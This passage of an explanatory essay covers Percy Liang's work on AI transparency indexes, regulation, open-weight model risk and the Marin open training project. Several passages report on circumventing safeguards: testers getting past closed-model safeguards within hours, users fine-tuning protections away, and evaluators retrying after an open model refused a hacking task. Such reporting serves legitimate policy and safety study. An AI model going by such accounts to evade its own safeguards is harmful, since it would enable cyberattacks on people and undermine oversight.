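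The critics also objected to the index's weighting. By their count, releasing a model's weights and training data was worth three points out of 100. Although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, the model scored 48, including half the points for methods and basic facts about the model. They warned that large companies could raise their scores by hiring people to write documents of little value.

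The index's authors replied that releasing weights earned points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had received points on five of the six even though its weights were not public. The index's authors also said that a developer could earn points by stating that it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalize researchers for failing to deny things that nobody had reason to suspect. The critics also corrected their own first version, which had overlooked the point for full access to a model.

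Several changes in the 2025 edition address these complaints, though the critique may not have prompted them. On about seven indicators, companies now earn points directly for releasing weights, code or data, or for publishing what outsiders need to repeat their tests. A company that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by explaining which figures it lacks and why. As the critics had asked, Wan and colleagues also report how much scores rose when companies contested them. They score only companies, so a research collaboration like the one behind BLOOM-Z would no longer appear.

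The critics had also found factual errors. The team had marked the ownership of the computers used to train BLOOM-Z as undisclosed, although a paper linked from the model's documentation gave this information. Such errors may have been common. In the 2025 edition, the AI agent that searched alongside the team found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team had no such help in 2023.

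The 2025 scores give the critique mixed support. The five companies with open-weight models averaged 50, compared with 35 for the eight with closed models. Most of that gap comes from IBM's score, and excluding IBM, the open-weight average is 39. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, all below OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic.

Some of the failings that lowered these three companies' scores were also failings by EleutherAI's own standard. On the five indicators about the contents and availability of training data, each company earned one point, for stating how much data it had used. They release their models' weights openly but not their training data. This is common. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

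But the index's weighting also affects the totals. Anthropic earned no points for compute and at most three of the 34 upstream points, while DeepSeek earned four points for compute alone and released its model weights. Anthropic still finished 14 points ahead overall, largely because DeepSeek earned nothing for describing how people use its model, its effects, or how it monitors problems after release. DeepSeek cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, but it could have reported on the use of its own chatbot. A company's upstream score is a better guide than its total to how much it discloses about building its model.

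The critics' prediction that big companies would do best has not come true. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished behind the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. But the seven companies that made the effort to write their own reports averaged 54, while the six that did not averaged 25. Some of this difference may arise because secretive companies are less willing to take part.

A similar scorecard that includes noncommercial developers produced different results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act calls for. Apertus 70B, which a Swiss public consortium built with the Act in mind, came first with 38 out of 42 points. The consortium released the model's weights, data and training code.

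### Proposals for regulators

Companies can ignore the index, and most of those the team approached in 2025 did. Liang has also co-signed several proposals about what governments should require or encourage.

In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, including Liang, checked ten developers against the European Parliament's draft of the law. They scored each developer from 0 to 4 on 12 requirements that they could assess from public information, for a maximum of 48. BLOOM scored 36, GPT-4 scored 25 and Anthropic's Claude scored 7. Developers did especially badly at describing copyrighted training data. The team thought most developers could improve a great deal by copying what others already did. The scores are a poor guide to compliance today, since the EU rewrote these requirements before passing the law.

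AI companies' terms of service often forbid testing that reveals dangerous flaws, so researchers who try to make a chatbot misbehave may lose their accounts or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, including Liang and one of the index's critics, Aviya Skowron, asked companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, protects these testers from account suspensions, for instance by letting independent reviewers approve researchers in advance.

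The proposal would make it safer to study models that are already available, but it would not give outsiders access to unreleased ones. In the 2025 index, a company earns credit on one indicator for disclosing its policy on legal action against good-faith testers, which is not the same as promising not to sue them.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, including Liang, examines what different kinds of regulation can achieve. The "alignment problem" in the title is that a rule may not fit the harm it is meant to prevent, or may serve one goal while undermining another. Testing a system for racial bias, for example, may require data about people's race that privacy rules discourage companies from collecting.

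Disclosure helps when the problem is that outsiders lack information. It does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and it achieves little if nobody can check the information or act on it. Licensing can stop a release, but the regulator needs a reliable test of which models are safe enough, and an expensive process would favor large companies. HELM's results show that such a test is hard to find, since a model's score can depend heavily on the format of the prompt. Audits can check a company's claims, but auditors need agreed standards, access to the company's systems, and independence from the companies that pay them.

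Liang also co-authored *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a *Science* article with Bommasani and others. They argued that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help to produce it. They suggested that governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers. Liang had taken a similar position on open models the year before, telling Air Street Press that there was so far little compelling evidence that they added risk, but that people should keep watching for it.

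The main objection, made by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, is that evidence of severe harm may arrive too late. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. AI companies also control much of the relevant evidence, so a high standard of proof gives them an incentive not to look for it. Some harms, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, might happen without clear warning.

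Bommasani and colleagues can reply that their proposals do not involve waiting, because governments can require disclosure and monitoring now. Casper and his co-authors want much the same measures as a first step. This answers the point about companies controlling the evidence, but leaves open when a government should block a model whose danger is plausible but unproven. In 2024 many of the same researchers, including Liang, had called for a plan that would set out in advance which policy responses should follow from which findings. Such a plan would shorten the delay, but only for dangers that somebody had anticipated and could measure.

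Liang told Air Street Press that people who believe the most catastrophic predictions "just shouldn't build models at all". This does not help much here, because many people are less certain and still want protection against a disaster they consider unlikely.

### What the law now requires

The EU AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties to follow a year later. For models already on the market by the first date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must also give regulators more detailed documentation on request and give information to businesses that build on their models, but they don't have to publish either. An official Code of Practice, which Bommasani helped write, encourages companies to consider publishing more. Wan and colleagues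 expect the required summaries to raise scores in future editions of the index.

Two relevant California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In 2024, Liang cited this law as a reason for optimism, saying it would "compel the disclosure of training datasets", but it requires only a high-level description of them. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met the deadline with documents that varied in detail, while xAI challenged the law in court.

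The second law, SB 53, concerns catastrophic risks. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a plan for managing these risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither the EU nor California requires a company to tell the public how much compute or energy it used to train a model.

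## The case for open models and the Marin project

The EU and California rules cover what companies must disclose about a model, but they do not settle whether a company should let others download it. Liang's view on that question became firmer between 2022 and 2024.

In May 2022 Liang and three Stanford colleagues published *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. At the time, each developer decided for itself what to release, and some released their weights while others kept everything private. Liang and his colleagues proposed a review board to which outside researchers could apply for access to a model for a stated purpose, which was much more limited than letting anyone download it.

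In March 2023 a Stanford team that included Liang released Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models. The team spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and less than $100 on computing to fine-tune the LLaMA model on them. About a week later it took down Alpaca's public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters, but left the data and training code online. Meta had meant LLaMA for approved researchers only, but copies of its weights were already circulating on the internet.

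### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out the benefits and risks of open models in more detail. Liang was one of its 25 authors. The paper defines a model as "open" if its weights are widely available, a looser standard than Liang's own for open source.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can get access to them, and users can modify them more freely than a company's paid interface allows. Users can also run them on their own computers, so a hospital does not have to send patient records to the developer. But the developer cannot withdraw a model once people have copies, and usually cannot see how they use it.

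Letting people alter a model may also reduce homogenization, since applications that start from the same model can end up behaving differently. This fits the 2022 experiments in which fine-tuning a whole model reduced the overlap in failures.

To judge the dangers, Kapoor and colleagues ask about *marginal risk*, the harm a released model adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search or closed models, already allow. A language model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, for example, but so may Wikipedia. Their method has six steps, which they applied to the use of software to find security flaws in other software:

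1. **Identify the threat.** Someone uses a model to search for flaws to attack. The attackers may be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Free tools already automate much of the search. Fuzzers, for instance, feed a program odd inputs until it breaks.
3. **Describe the defenses without open models.** Organizations layer their defenses so that one flaw is not enough, run the same tools on their own systems, and pay outsiders to report what they find.
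4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The team knew of no case in which attackers had successfully automated the search with an open model. Companies can monitor closed models more easily, but they may struggle to tell an attacker looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use language models too. Researchers had already used them to extend the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool.
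6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumes that better models will not tip the balance sharply toward attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case. They found it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned image models let people with no special skill make pictures of a particular person, and several incidents had already caused clear harm.

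Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed all the steps. So the evidence for added risk was weak in 2024 partly because researchers had measured so little of that risk. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

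In the 2023 policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor, Liang and colleagues had already warned that licensing, or making developers liable for what users do, would probably hurt open developers most. They thought some measures would work better further down the supply chain than at the model itself.

### Liang's view in 2024

Later in 2024 Liang, whose company Together AI hosts open models, told Air Street Press that there was no trade-off between openness and safety and that "openness is essential for safety". He gave three reasons:

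- Researchers need access to weights for much of their safety work. Some studies of Meta's Llama might never have happened without it.
- Outsiders can audit open systems. Liang pointed to open-source software such as Linux, which he considers more secure and more trusted because it is open.
- Openness lets many more people build and change models, which keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

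He added that testers routinely got past the safeguards on closed models within hours.

His point about research is the strongest. Even the UK government's AI Security Institute, which worries about the misuse of open models, needs weights for some of its own safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The comparison with Linux is weaker. Programmers can read Linux's source code, find a fault and share a fix, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Most developers of open-weight models also do not publish their training data.

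Liang advises people who believe the most catastrophic predictions not to build models. This is a reasonable challenge to a company that makes such predictions while building ever stronger models. But someone who expects other companies to keep building can still prefer models that their developers can withdraw. Kapoor and colleagues do not address that position, because they leave AI takeover scenarios out of their analysis.

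### Objections to open release

Kapoor and colleagues accept that releasing weights is irreversible and that users can train away a model's safeguards. Stanford could take down Alpaca's demo, but no developer can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concludes that this loss of control makes many standard security measures ineffective, and recommends controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of entire models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, with each model's openness based on a risk assessment.

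Liang's point about closed models' safeguards has become less convincing since 2024. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks or the biology tasks with possible military or terrorist uses. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. A determined attacker might still have got past Opus's safeguards, but it would have taken effort.

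Assessing only the marginal risk of each new model can miss risk that builds up over several releases, because once people can download a model, it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, and each of ten successive models raises that figure by 2 percentage points. Each release looks nearly harmless, but together they triple the success rate to 30%.

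An analyst can avoid this by following the six steps literally, since they start from the risk that would exist without *any* open models. But a developer about to release a model will naturally compare it with the models people can already download, because holding it back would not remove those. That comparison makes sense for a single release, but it is a misleading guide to whether companies should keep releasing better models.

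Users can also make a model more dangerous after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that they may fine-tune away its protections, and recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation.

### The 2026 evidence on cyberattacks

Liang's 2024 judgment that there was little evidence of added risk no longer holds for cyberattacks.

In July 2026 AISI reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the leading closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months earlier.

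Open models were also cheaper. A long attempt on such a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable. Safeguards were little obstacle, because when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers just tried again. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results are better evidence of what the models can do than of how much harm they cause.

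In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published evidence from real attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about hacking software that uses AI agents. The NCSC, quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to models without permission. This fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that capable open-source models would probably make attack tools easier to build.

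This is the kind of evidence that Kapoor and colleagues could not find in 2024. It does not show how much of the rise comes from open models, because some attackers use resellers instead. The NCSC also said that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which supports the 2024 paper's optimism about defense. But more attacks happen when they become faster and cheaper, which adds risk even if every technique is old.

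The paper's assumptions about defenders seem less likely to hold. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Defenders with access to the best closed models get time to prepare before similar open models appear. They would lose that time if companies released the weights of their best models immediately. So there is a trade-off between openness and safety for hacking, although Liang had denied this.

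### How Marin works

Liang and David Hall created Marin at Stanford in 2024 and announced it in May 2025. The project shares its research process as well as its model weights. Its researchers propose experiments on public GitHub pages, run them with public code, and let anyone watch the training curves live. Earlier projects such as BLOOM and OLMo had also published logs, but the Marin team works in the open by default.

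Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* resembles a laboratory notebook. In one experiment, the team compared many passes over high-quality data with a few passes over lower-quality data and concluded that "there's no data like more data." In another entry, the team writes that a filter based on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, "seems" to work better than two alternatives, then notes that this is a loose end.

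The first large model, Marin 8B, has 8 billion parameters. According to Hall (2026) in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests, which had been the goal. In its retrospective on the model, Marin says the team had not planned the training phases in advance and reacted to changing timelines and new data.

Marin 32B was harder to train. Liang posted its loss curve online during training, and it showed sudden spikes. According to Marin's report on the problem, some outsiders told the team that the model was doomed, while others thought it would probably recover. The spikes got worse, and the team eventually fixed them by adding QK norm, which limits the size of certain numbers in the model's attention mechanism.

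Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes another fault, a mathematics dataset that contaminated the final stage of training. Contamination usually means that the training data overlaps with the test data. The team cleaned the data, changed how they shuffled it and repeated the stage. The finished model outperformed Olmo 2 32B, until then the best fully open model of its kind.

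Outsiders can check what went into Marin 32B, including what the team removed, whereas a company could have made the same repairs in private. Liang had asked for this kind of openness in 2024.

### Predicting results before training

Before a large run, Marin's team publishes a forecast of the final loss. For a language model, loss measures how well it predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its average loss over $N$ tokens is

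$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

The team makes its forecasts by training small models and extending the trend. In a simplified example, models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing reach losses of 3.5, 3.0 and 2.75. The improvement halves from 0.5 to 0.25, so the next one should be 0.125, which gives a forecast of 2.625 for 1,000 units.

In 2026 the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. Liang (2026) explained in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that "we want to know it'll be good before we even start training". He reported that the actual loss was lower than the forecast, and Hall puts it within 1%. In the usual units, a loss of 2.252 means that the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 10.5%. A loss 1% lower would raise this to about 10.8%.

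Publishing the forecast first prevents the team from adjusting it to fit the result. The test is still narrow, since a model can predict text well without being good at a particular job, such as fixing software.

### Marin 535B-A23B

The team's largest model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token. Each of its main layers contains 384 small networks, known as experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and two further experts process every token.

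Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the team first trained four smaller models, with between 1.6 and 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the computing planned for the full run. Small tests exposed faults that the team might otherwise have met at full scale. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) describes a setup that looked fine until the researchers raised one learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The largest spike in the gradient was about six times the median at the original rate, about 60 times at a rate 20% higher, and about 700 times at a rate 40% higher. The researchers changed the setup before the launch.

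Training began in August 2026, and pretraining finished on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens. The team had expected pretraining to last until December 1. Huxiu reports that the planned training compute was about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly 2.7% of the threshold in California's SB 53.

The published forecast was for a score on Paloma, a standard benchmark of how well a model predicts text. In early September Hall wrote that the run was in line with the team's predictions. Dial's November 9 post includes the training loss for the entire run, but training loss is a different measurement from the Paloma score and cannot show whether the forecast was accurate.

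Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. The team did change the data mix partway through, so a score better than the forecast could come from those changes. A worse score would be clear evidence that something had gone wrong. The 129-billion-parameter model and a smaller one, Snowball, give some reason for confidence, since both finished within 1% of their targets without any loss spikes.

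### Who pays, and how far behind Marin is

The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing for the 535B run. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which made the 768 chips. Google had donated the computing for the 8B and 32B models through its TPU Research Cloud. Nvidia and Google both benefit when more organizations train models on their chips. Open Athena, a nonprofit that David Siegel and three others founded in 2024, employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. Their number grew from one to ten in about a year.

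Dial writes that the team wanted to produce the best model it could by December with the donated chips, so it chose designs that used the hardware efficiently and stayed close to what had already worked. Although Marin makes its decisions in public, the scale of its research depends on a few donors.

Snowball gives the best indication of how Marin compares with other developers. It has 67 billion parameters, of which it uses about 2 billion at a time, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and considers it about as good as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. On the benchmarks the team chose, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13 and GPT-OSS 8.93, where lower is better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

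Marin made the estimate itself, although anyone can inspect the rules behind it. The estimate compares Snowball only with open-weight models of about its size, so the gap to the strongest closed models is probably larger.

Liang has said that AI needs the kind of shared development that produced Linux. Marin has only begun to work that way. Feuer says Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. One of those researchers, Harshit Varma of Berkeley, trained a version that was better at command-line tasks.

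Snowball's release probably added little risk of misuse, because stronger open models of its size were already available. Marin could not make that argument if its models caught up with the best ones.
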